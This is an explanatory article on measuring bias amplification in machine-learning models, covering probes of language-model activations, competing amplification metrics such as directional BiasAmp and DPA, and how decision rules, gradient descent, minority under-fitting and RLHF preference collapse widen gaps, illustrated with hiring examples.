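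The probe gave a different result, ranking a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. Villuri and colleagues trained it on activations from problems with 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure.

The probe might have been detecting odd sentences rather than bad logic. To check, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which are needed to judge whether a conclusion follows. A probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, which means that much of the signal was just the plausibility of the sentence. But in some pairs, the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, as in "the editor thanked the author" for "the author thanked the editor". On these pairs, the probe scored 59% without the premises and 92% with them, so the model did seem to compute something about the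 logic.

The probe did not find a judgement in every task. When the model had to track an ant's position on a grid, the probe scored only 58% on longer paths, presumably because the model could not do the task. This low score makes the high scores on the logic problems more credible.

Most of the judgement was available without a probe. Before it answers, the model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and it gives the answer with the larger number. The lead of "yes" over "no" ranked 89% of the pairs correctly, but "yes" was always ahead, so the model always answered "yes". If the lead were 3.5 for every valid conclusion and 2.5 for every invalid one, for example, the model would say "yes" to both kinds, yet a cutoff of 3 instead of 0 would separate them perfectly. The real leads overlapped, but a single adjusted cutoff still raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing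 the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

For a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over this simple lead shrank to less than one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of the "hidden knowledge" described by other researchers is already present in a model's output numbers. They also found that when models wrote out conclusions in their own words, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison to predictions made from the model's outputs alone.

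The same effect could hide a bias in hiring. Suppose a language model answers "yes" or "no" to whether an employer should interview an applicant, and "yes" scores 3.5 higher than "no" for a CV with a man's name but only 2.5 higher for the same CV with a woman's. An auditor who records only the answers will find that the model recommends interviewing both applicants. If the employer later has too many candidates and raises the cutoff to 3, only the woman will be rejected. The auditor could find this bias without access to the model's internals if the vendor supplies the output probabilities.

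### Why a readable signal may not be the one the model uses

Even if a probe can predict an applicant's sex from a hiring model's activations with 95% accuracy, the model may not use sex in its scores. Training fits the probe's weights to find sex, but the model computes its scores with different weights. For example, a toy model might compute two numbers for each CV, one for skill and one for sex, and calculate the score as 10 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe could read the applicant's sex perfectly, though sex has no effect on the score. Representing sex also helps a real language model with tasks unrelated to hiring, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

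A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and they match for women and differ for men. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone predicts sex, and a simple probe that takes a weighted sum of the two would rank men and women no better than chance. But a later neuron could respond whenever the two activations match, and lower women's scores.

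A successful probe may detect something other than the property it is named for, just as the probe for valid logic partly detected plausible sentences. A probe for sex might instead detect career breaks. It would then misclassify men who had taken one, and an auditor might not notice if the sample contained few such men.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. They can do this by editing the model's internal representations. In the toy model, changing the number for sex would leave every score the same. Villuri and colleagues did not edit the activations this way, and they describe their probes as correlational.

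Even without such an experiment, a vendor or auditor with access to the model can use a probe to decide what to test. If the probe shows that a model represents women's career breaks differently from men's, they can submit the same CV with and without a break, each under a woman's name and a man's name. The model that penalised career breaks only under a woman's name would fail this test, although it would have passed one that swapped names on CVs without breaks.

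## The difference between reproducing a bias and amplifying it

An auditor who finds that a hiring model accepts fewer women than men still doesn't know how much of the gap the model added. The managers whose decisions served as labels may have favoured men just as strongly, less strongly, or not at all. To find out, the auditor has to compare the gap in the model's outputs with a baseline, such as the gap in the managers' decisions.

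A model reproduces a bias if its outputs show the same gap as the baseline, amplifies it if they show a larger gap in the same direction, and dampens it if they show a smaller one. The model forms a new bias if its outputs show a gap where the baseline has none, or a gap in the opposite direction from the baseline's.

| | Men labelled suitable | Women labelled suitable | Men the model accepts | Women the model accepts |
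|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Amplified | 30% | 20% | 36% | 14% |
| Dampened | 30% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Newly formed | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |

The models in the top and bottom rows accept the same shares of men and women, so an auditor could not tell from their outputs alone which had copied its bias and which had formed it.

Not all researchers use the terms this way. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which studies a language model for medical text, counts a bias as amplified when it runs in a different direction from the bias in the text. In the terms used here, that bias is newly formed.

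### Three possible baselines

Training data are the natural baseline for finding out what training added, but they can mislead if the applicants change. Suppose managers labelled 30% of men and 20% of women suitable in the training data, but 30% of men and 12% of women among this year's applicants. A model that agrees with every one of this year's labels will have a gap of 18 points, which amplifies the 10-point gap in the training data even though it exactly reproduces the gap in the new labels. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) uses the test labels as its baseline to separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

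A third option is to compare the model's outputs with real-world data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) did this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. The paper measured how strongly the model linked occupations to "he" or "she", and scored the same outputs against several baselines. The score was +0.137 against an equal split between the pronouns, +0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The same outputs can therefore count as a large increase in bias, a small increase or a decrease, depending on the baseline.

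Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) object in *How I Met Your Bias* that some claims of amplification rest only on comparisons with real-world statistics. If women make up a smaller share of the engineers an image generator draws than of real engineers, the same may be true of its training pictures. A developer needs to know whether the model reproduced the bias in those pictures or amplified it, because the remedy could be either to collect different pictures or to change the model.

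### Counting the cooks

The first widely used measure came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied models that look at a picture and predict both what is going on and whether the person is a man or a woman. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

*b*(cooking, woman) = cooking pictures with a woman ÷ cooking pictures with a woman or a man

This score was 0.66 in the training data and 0.84 in the model's predictions for new pictures, so the amplification for cooking was 0.18. The paper's abstract gives the figures differently, with cooking "over 33% more likely" to involve women in the data and a disparity of 68% in the predictions. Those percentages are the share of women minus the share of men, about 67 − 33 in the data and 84 − 16 in the predictions. Women were actually about twice as common as men among the cooks in the data, and about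 five times as common in the predictions.

Zhao and colleagues calculated overall amplification by taking the majority sex for each activity, subtracting its share in the training data from its share in the predictions, and averaging the results. The average was 0.050 for activities in the imSitu dataset and 0.036 for objects in the COCO dataset. Only 46% of the imSitu activities showed any amplification, but those with a strong initial skew tended to become more skewed. The activity "tuning", for example, went from 88% male to entirely male.

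### What the first measure missed

Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in this measure, which a hiring example can show. Suppose managers label 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women suitable, so men make up 80% of the suitable applicants. One model's only mistakes are rejecting the ten suitable women. Men are then 100% of the people it accepts, and the measure gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Another model's only mistakes are accepting the ten unsuitable men. Men are then 50 of the 60 people it accepts, and the measure gives only 0.03, even though both models made ten mistakes that favoured men and widened the gap in acceptance rates by 20 percentage points.

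The measure can also pick the wrong group when one is larger than the other. Suppose 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women are suitable. Women are twice as likely to be suitable, but men make up 60% of the suitable applicants because three times as many men applied. The measure therefore treats suitability as linked to men. If a model accepts every woman and no men, it scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias, although the model has exaggerated the existing link between being a woman and being suitable as far as possible.

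This happened with a real dataset, COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its pictures of people with ovens, which is less than their share of the dataset, so ovens are linked to women. The model strengthened that link by predicting even fewer men with ovens, but the measure recorded a change of −0.10.

A third fault is that the measure does not distinguish a model that predicts the object from the person's sex from one that predicts the sex from the object. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, but Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The share rose because the model labelled too many people with keyboards as men, so a developer who worked on the keyboard detector would have been fixing the wrong part.

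Much of the amplification in COCO also depended on the cutoff the model used to assign labels. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff to match the true share, the average amplification on the test pictures fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had proposed lowered it only to 0.021. The amplification still affected anyone who used the original system, but most of it seems to have come from a general tendency to predict "man" rather than from stereotypes about particular objects.

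### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement that gives a separate score for each direction:

BiasAmp = [1 ÷ (number of groups × number of outcomes)] × Σ [*y*Δ + (1 − *y*)(−Δ)]

The sum runs over every pair of a group and an outcome, such as women and "suitable". The formula has two other terms:

- *y* is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, *y* = 1 if P(group and outcome) > P(group) × P(outcome).
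- Δ is the difference between the predictions and the labels. To measure how a person's group affects the predicted outcome, Δ is the share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome, minus the share whose labels have it. To measure the reverse, Δ is the share of people with the outcome whom the model assigns to the group, minus the true share.

If *y* is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so a fall in an already low rate counts as amplification. Hiring models don't normally predict an applicant's sex, so only the effect of sex on the predicted outcome matters for them.

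Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and managers label 30% of the men and 20% of the women suitable, or 26% of all applicants. A model then accepts 36% of the men and 14% of the women.

| Step | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled suitable | 180 of 600 (0.30) | 80 of 400 (0.20) |
| P(group and suitable) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| P(group) × P(suitable) | 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 | 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.104 |
| *y* | 1 | 0 |
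| The model accepts | 216 of 600 (0.36) | 56 of 400 (0.14) |
| Δ | 0.36 − 0.30 = +0.06 | 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06 |
| Contribution to the sum | 1 × 0.06 = 0.06 | 1 × −(−0.06) = 0.06 |

There are two groups and one outcome, so the score is (0.06 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = 0.06. If the model had accepted 30% of the men and 20% of the women, both values of Δ would be 0, and so would the score.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers calculate amplification differently. The gap in this example grows from 10 points to 22, and the directional score is half of that increase, or 0.06. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, subtracts the gap in the data from the model's gap, which would give 0.12 here. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives 216/272 − 180/260, or about 0.10.

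One training run may not be enough to measure bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky found that networks with similar accuracy could differ a good deal in how much they amplified bias because of the random numbers used in training. They recommend repeating the training and reporting a confidence interval. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave a fairness result without error bars.

### Why a score of 0 does not mean fair

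The model that accepts 30% of men and 20% of women scores 0, but its impact ratio is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The gap between the acceptance rates is about 3.5 standard errors, so the model has an adverse impact on women. It would still score 0 if it rejected all 80 suitable women and accepted 80 unsuitable ones.

A perfectly accurate model always scores 0, because its predictions match the labels. A score of 0 is reassuring if the labels are correct, as they may be for pictures of ovens. But Model A in the first section, which copied the managers' biased decisions, also scores 0 when those decisions are the baseline, while Model B, which picked everyone who would have done well, scores −0.1. If the baseline is instead who would have done well, Model B has no bias and Model A has a newly formed one. The measure does not determine which baseline an employer should use.

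Wang and Russakovsky found something similar in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will commit another crime. Its amplification score was close to 0 at almost every cutoff. Yet at all realistic cutoffs, the two racial groups they compared had very different false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend that COMPAS had classed as high risk. The labels in this field usually come from arrest records, which can reflect past bias. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that a lack of amplification should not count as evidence of fairness here.

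*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) does report amplification in a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data. The ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable outcomes fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.37 in the model's predictions. This finding and the earlier one can both be right, since the earlier one is about the predictions of COMPAS itself and this one is about a new model. They also use different measures. If the labels for a hiring model accepted 30% of men and 20% of women, and the model accepted 20% and 10%, the gap would still be 10 points and the directional score would be 0, but the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. The ratio may matter more for a rejected group.

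### Balanced data and the DPA measure

If managers label 25% of men and 25% of women suitable, suitability is not linked to gender, so *y* is 0 for both groups. A model that accepts 30% of men and 20% of women then has Δ values of +0.05 and −0.05. The formula reverses both signs, and the contributions cancel to give a score of 0. The directional measure misses a bias that the model formed from balanced data.

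Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, imagine a dataset in which half of the cooking pictures show women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, the labels look balanced. A model may still learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women, which would skew its predictions.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measured "leakage", or how well a second program can guess a person's sex from the other labels in a picture. The program was right about 68% of the time when given the true labels in COCO and imSitu. The paper defined amplification as how much more often a program was right when given a model's predicted labels instead, after allowing for the model's ordinary mistakes. Balancing the data more strictly reduced leakage from the true labels faster than from the predictions, so amplification hardly changed.

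Leakage works on balanced data but does not separate the two directions. Tokas and colleagues combined the two ideas in a measure called Directional Predictability Amplification, or DPA. To measure the effect of sex on outcomes, they train one program to predict the true labels from a person's sex and another to predict the model's outputs from it. They first add random errors to the true labels so that these are only as accurate as the model. If *D* is how well the first program does and *M* is how well the second does, then:

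DPA = (*M* − *D*) ÷ (*M* + *D*)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model reduced the bias. Dividing by the sum also makes the same increase count for more when the data had little bias. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03. One drawback is that a rise from 0 to 0.001 also gives 1.

Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on nine image models trained on a balanced set of 14,600 pictures. The directional measure gave every model 0. DPA ranked the models in the same order as a separate estimate, which used their internals to gauge how much the idea of "male" or "female" influenced their predictions. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimate could be wrong too, and the highest DPA was only about 0.003.

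DPA is less suitable for hiring, as Tokas and colleagues point out. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply and an employer hires 25% of each. The directional measure treats these data as unbiased, but DPA treats them as biased because the four combinations of sex and outcome are not equally common. A program that always guessed "rejected" would be right 75% of the time without learning anything about sex. DPA may then understate amplification, because it counts a bias that isn't in the data. It also gives only a net figure, which can hide opposite changes in different groups or jobs.

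### Towards equality and past it

Amplifying a bias can bring a workforce closer to equal numbers of men and women. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and managers label 160 of the men (20%) and 80 of the women (40%) suitable. A model accepts 120 men (15%) and 120 women (60%). Its directional score is (0.05 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.125, so it has amplified a bias in favour of women. But half of the people it accepts are women, compared with a third of those labelled suitable. By the measure of Zhao and colleagues, which is based on the make-up of the accepted group, bias falls by 0.17. An employer will use the directional score if it cares about each applicant's chances, but may prefer Zhao and colleagues' measure if it cares about the composition of its staff.

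Language models sometimes overrepresent women while still following gender stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the openings of stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. All ten models produced fewer men on average than US labour statistics would suggest. Even so, the models' ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched the labour force.

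This general shift towards women amplifies the existing skew in occupations that women already dominate and dampens it in heavily male ones. Chen and colleagues also found that models often portrayed occupations with slightly more men than women, such as law, as mostly female, which is a new bias compared with the labour force. They suspect that post-training caused the shift, because GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training, made 82% of its main characters men. But newer models differ from GPT-2 XL in many other ways.

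van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, separate a general shift from the exaggeration of existing differences. They had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations, and then fitted a curve relating each group's share in the profiles to its real share. The height of the curve shows whether the models favour a group across the board, and a slope above 1 means that they exaggerate the differences between occupations. The share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low on average, and that of Hispanic workers 17 points too high. All four models also exaggerated the differences between typically male and typically female jobs. These are comparisons with labour statistics, so they don't establish how much of the distortion was already in the training text.

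### The image generator that seemed to amplify

Researchers can sometimes check an image generator's training data directly. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions are public. They used it to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations, then compared the share of women with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. They measured amplification as the increase in that share's distance from 50%. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, so the distance grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all the occupations was 12.57 points.

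Most of this apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with training captions that were worded differently. Prompts like "A photo of the face of an engineer" don't mention sex, but captions often do, especially when the person's sex is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned the sex of 68% of the female mechanics in the training pictures, but only 30% of the male ones. Among the engineers whose captions did not mention sex, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

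| Training pictures and prompts in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of the captions specify a man or a woman. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation, so their averages don't measure newly formed biases of that kind. Still, the drop from 12.57 to 4.35 is good evidence that the first comparison greatly overstated what the model had added, although someone who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten pictures sees the same skew either way.

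Comparisons of this kind also depend on the tool that labels the generated pictures. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators that take no prompt, which avoids the mismatch between prompts and captions. On a dataset of celebrities' faces, the share of pictures with a clear-cut feature, such as glasses, changed by about 0.7 percentage points on average between the data and the output. For features that come in degrees, such as smiling, the change was at least 3.25 points. Many faces lie close to the tool's line between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it.

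Roos and colleagues found that a single trained image generator can both dampen and amplify a bias. They trained generators on pictures with a known skew and then varied the generation settings. One setting controlled how closely the generator followed the requested category. At low values, the skew in the output could fall below the skew in the data, and at high values it rose above it. In Stable Diffusion, changing only the number of steps used to produce a picture moved the share of men in pictures of lawyers between 94.9% and 98.7%. An amplification score therefore describes a model together with its settings, much as the score for COCO depended on the cutoff, and an employer who changes the model or its settings needs to measure again.

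## How training amplifies bias

A model can amplify a bias even if it estimates every probability in its training data correctly. Training usually produces scores, and an employer using the model still needs a rule to turn them into decisions. That rule alone can widen a gap between groups. Training can also widen the gap, both in simple models that anyone can read and in large networks.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

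Suppose managers hired 70 out of 100 applicants with a certain kind of CV, and nothing in the CVs distinguishes those 70 from the other 30. A well-trained model gives all 100 a score of 0.7. If the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts all 100, whereas the managers hired only 70.

The employer could instead accept each of these applicants at random with a probability of 70%. This would preserve the split but cause more errors. Accepting everyone matches the managers' decisions 70% of the time, while accepting at random matches them only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who wants as few errors as possible will accept everyone, which amplifies the split. Language models can likewise either output the most likely next word every time or draw words at random according to their probabilities. An employer that wants the same CV to get the same answer every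 time has a good reason to prefer the first method.

The effect on a gap between groups depends on where the groups lie relative to the cutoff. In these examples, the only useful thing the model knows about applicants is their sex:

| Men the managers accepted | Women the managers accepted | Men the model accepts | Women the model accepts | Gap before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 100% | 0% | 15 → 100 |
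| 80% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 15 → 0 |
| 35% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 15 → 0 |

The same rule can amplify a bias enormously or remove it, though in the last row it does so by rejecting everyone.

Most models have more information about applicants than this. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for how bias amplification shrinks as the inputs become more informative. It considers two outcomes whose inputs follow bell curves with centres *D* standard deviations apart. If the more common outcome holds in 75% of cases, the formula shows that the most accurate possible classifier predicts it in 98.8% of cases when *D* is 0.5, 89% when *D* is 1, and 79% when *D* is 2. The figure falls to 75% only when *D* reaches about 4.

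Leino and colleagues define bias amplification as predicting an outcome more often than it occurs, whether or not the data contain any groups. They also found it in real data on drug use, where the more common outcome held for 78% of people and a simple classifier predicted it 12 percentage points too often.

They call this amplification unavoidable because any other rule based on the same inputs would make more errors. Better inputs would reduce it, though. If an employer added a work sample to the CV, the model would have to guess the usual outcome for fewer applicants.

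### Many weak clues

A hiring model may receive hundreds of inputs, such as hobbies or turns of phrase, that each provide very little information about an applicant. Leino and colleagues found that training can give such inputs too much weight when there are few examples to learn from. They studied logistic regression, which bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs, and trained it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment described in the first section.

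In one experiment with artificial data, two outcomes were equally common. Each outcome had one strong clue, but a large number of weak clues all pointed towards one of the two. The best possible classifier would have predicted each outcome half the time, but with 1,000 weak clues, the trained models predicted the outcome those clues favoured about 74% of the time.

Small errors in the weights can add up to a large one. Suppose a CV contains 100 weak clues in the applicant's favour, and each should add 0.005 to the total. Together they add 0.5, which raises an otherwise even score from 0.50 to 0.62. If training gives every clue twice its proper weight, the score rises to 0.73. The errors roughly cancel out when about as many clues point the other way, so the problem arises when most point in one direction. If the favourable clues are also more common in men's CVs, the excess weight will benefit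 men. This effect on men is an extrapolation, since Leino and colleagues measured how often models predicted an outcome, not how they treated men and women.

The effect faded as training data grew, and it also depended on the training method. Leino and colleagues found the same bias in a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, when they trained it by gradient descent, but little bias when they used a different algorithm. This suggests that much of the bias came from how gradient descent approaches a solution, not from the data alone.

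Anyone can read the weights of these models, so a model doesn't have to be opaque to amplify a bias. But reading the weights might not reveal the problem, because an engineer who sees a weight of 0.01 can't tell from the number that it should have been 0.005.

This kind of amplification can sometimes be removed without reducing accuracy, unlike the kind that comes from choosing the most likely answer. Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential inputs and set the other weights to zero. On a prostate dataset, where the two outcomes were about equally common, the original models predicted one of them nearly every time and were only 53% accurate. Dropping the weak inputs cut that outcome's excess share of predictions from 47 percentage points to 10 and raised accuracy to 90%. On a colon dataset, the same method reduced the excess only from 23.1 to 22.6 points. It also worked on a deep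 network that judged whether faces were "attractive", where the excess fell from 7.7 points to 0.2 and accuracy rose slightly.

### When the group is easier to recognise than the answer

It is hard to find out what causes amplification in real datasets because researchers can't vary one property at a time. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an image task in which they could set the bias themselves. They took standard collections of small pictures, randomly labelled half of the categories "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained networks to tell the two apart. They then inverted the colours of some pictures and treated inverted and normal pictures as two groups. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion doesn't change what a picture shows, but a network can learn this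 pattern and use it to guess whether a picture is positive or negative.

They scored the networks with the directional measure and averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the categories. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias was close to its maximum and had little room to grow. They found no amplification in balanced data, but the directional measure would have missed it there.

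Bias amplification was high in small networks, lower in medium-sized ones, and higher again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on the feature that is easiest to detect, which here was inversion, while a very large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident.

Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, showed the same pattern. Amplification was lowest at a moderate strength, almost three times the strength that gave the best accuracy. A developer who adjusts this setting for accuracy alone would therefore get more amplification than necessary.

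More training data always improved accuracy, but amplification was highest with a moderate amount of data. Hall and colleagues think networks trained on very small sets amplified bias less because they memorised incidental details of their few examples and never learned the bias. Low amplification in a model trained on a few hundred CVs may therefore only mean that the model has learned very little.

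Amplification also changed greatly during training. It was strongest at the start, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. Early on, the networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, such as normal positive ones, but did very badly on the exceptions. Relying on inversion was the quickest way to lower the loss, but it gave the wrong answer for one picture in five. To reduce the loss further, the networks had to learn to recognise the objects.

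To check this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the object in each picture determined its group. With inversion, the easier feature, as the answer, the networks dampened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In another test, they overlaid two pictures, one showing the answer and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was hard to see and amplified it once that picture became clearly more visible than the answer picture.

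The most useful result for hiring is that the image networks amplified bias most when a person's group was easy to recognise and the correct answer was hard to tell. CVs fit that description, because a first name or the word "women's" makes an applicant's sex easy to recognise, while how well she would do the job is hard to judge. However, Hall and colleagues studied only pictures with two possible answers, so the effect may not be as large for CVs. They also point out an awkward problem for developers, who may have to build a model that predicts sex or race to find out how easily their own model could do so.

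### Small groups are learned last

Each training step follows the average loss, so a small group has little influence. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits this loss into a majority part and a minority part, and compares two possible end points of training. A "stereotypical" model fits the majority and ignores the minority, while a "representative" model fits everyone.

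Their theorem assumes that both parts of the loss are smooth. The slope and curvature of the minority's part must be at most *τ*, and the majority's part must have a curvature of at least *δ* near any point where it is almost flat. If *τ* is small enough compared with *δ*, each representative end point is paired with exactly one stereotypical end point, and their parameters differ by at most 4*τ*/*δ*. They also proved that, nearly everywhere, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, and that the exceptions all lie close to the stereotypical end points. Training can therefore continue for a long time almost as it would without the minority's data.

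A model with a single parameter *x* shows how slow the last part of training can be. Let the majority's loss be *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's be 0.01(*x* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Their sum is lowest at about 0.0099. Suppose training starts at −2 and each step is 0.01 times the slope of that sum. Training takes about 520 steps to reach 0, the majority's best point, and about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.0099.

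In this example, the last 450 steps barely help the minority, because a single parameter can't suit both groups. Longer training helps only if the model can treat the groups differently, as large networks can. In one image task where the minority made up about 3% of the data, the parameters of the stereotypical and representative networks differed by only 0.6%, yet getting from one to the other took 469 passes through the training data.

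Bachoc and colleagues also trained a network on US census data to predict whether people had a high income. High-income women, the minority group in this test, made up 3% of the data. The network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on these women than to reach 90% overall. A developer who stopped training once overall accuracy looked good would have a network that often mistook high-income women for low earners.

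Larger networks needed less extra training to learn a rare category. When Bachoc and colleagues removed 99% of the pictures in one category, the smallest network needed 450% more training to learn it and the largest needed 145% more. The researchers recommend larger networks and longer training. But these figures are based on accuracy on the training data, and a network can fit rare cases by memorising them.

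*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies errors on new cases and reaches a more complicated conclusion. It defines amplification differently, by comparing the gap in error between groups under one model trained on everybody with the gap under separate models for each group. Suppose separate models have an average error of 10 for men and 14 for women, while a joint model has 9 for men and 17 for women. The joint model widens the gap from 4 to 8, amplifying it by a factor of 2.

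Subramonian and colleagues' formulas hold under strong assumptions. The inputs follow bell curves, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, possibly with different weights for each group. The model is a much simplified neural network with no non-linear steps. The numbers of examples, inputs and parameters grow without limit, in fixed proportions. The researchers checked the formulas against simulations, and the results matched closely.

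In this setting, a joint model can amplify the gap even if both groups are equally large and no misleading cue links group to answer, so balancing the number of men and women in the data may not prevent this kind of amplification. Amplification was greatest when a model had many more parameters than examples and about as many input features as examples. Longer training increased amplification up to a plateau in models with more parameters than examples, but generally reduced the gap in models with fewer.

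The two papers use different measures, so this need not conflict with the advice to train large networks for longer. Extra training can help a large network fit a minority's training examples and still widen the gap between groups on new cases. To know when to stop, a developer would have to track each group's errors on held-out data during training.

Training one model on both groups can also help the group with the worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour did noticeably worse on green digits than on red ones, while a network trained on both did about equally well on each, because it could learn the shapes from the more reliable red labels. Pooling the data might help in the same way if managers had judged women's applications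 more erratically than men's but by the same underlying standard, though it would not help if they had applied a harsher standard to women.

### From a 60/40 preference to a 98/2 model

Post-training a language model can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Further training adjusts the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty, weighted by *β*, for moving away from the starting model.

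Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The usual reward model sets the difference between the two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, and *q* is the new probability of A, training maximises:

0.405*q* − *β*[*q* ln(*q*/0.5) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.5)]

The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the maximum, the slope with respect to *q* is zero:

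0.405 − *β* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = 0

If *β* is 0.1, the logarithm of the new odds is 4.05, so the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model gives answer A 98.3% of the time.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that, for any number of answers, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/*β*). With two answers, the new odds are therefore the starting odds times (raters' odds)^(1/*β*).

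| Penalty weight *β* | Probability of A, from even starting odds and a 60/40 preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999% if training runs to completion, though developers often stop earlier. Still, a model that Slocum and colleagues trained on preferences lost variety, frequently giving the doctor in its stories the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

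Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse". Their main concern is the influence of the starting model. Suppose it gives A only 1% of the time. Even with a *β* of 1 and a reward model that represents the raters perfectly, training raises A's share only to about 1.5%, so the model still almost always gives the answer that most raters like less. In their experiments with two language models, the starting models often strongly favoured one of two answers, while the reward models' preferences were more even.

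Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure and the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view when the starting odds are even, because removing the penalty would give 100/0. But a heavier penalty also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which makes things worse if that starting point is skewed. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model.

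Favouring the majority's answer is sometimes useful. If 40% of raters chose B by mistake, a model that nearly always gives A has corrected their errors, much as a majority vote would. Favouring the majority is harmful when the disagreement is genuine or the majority is biased. If 60% of raters slightly preferred answers that recommend the younger of two equally good applicants, training could make the model recommend the younger one almost every time.

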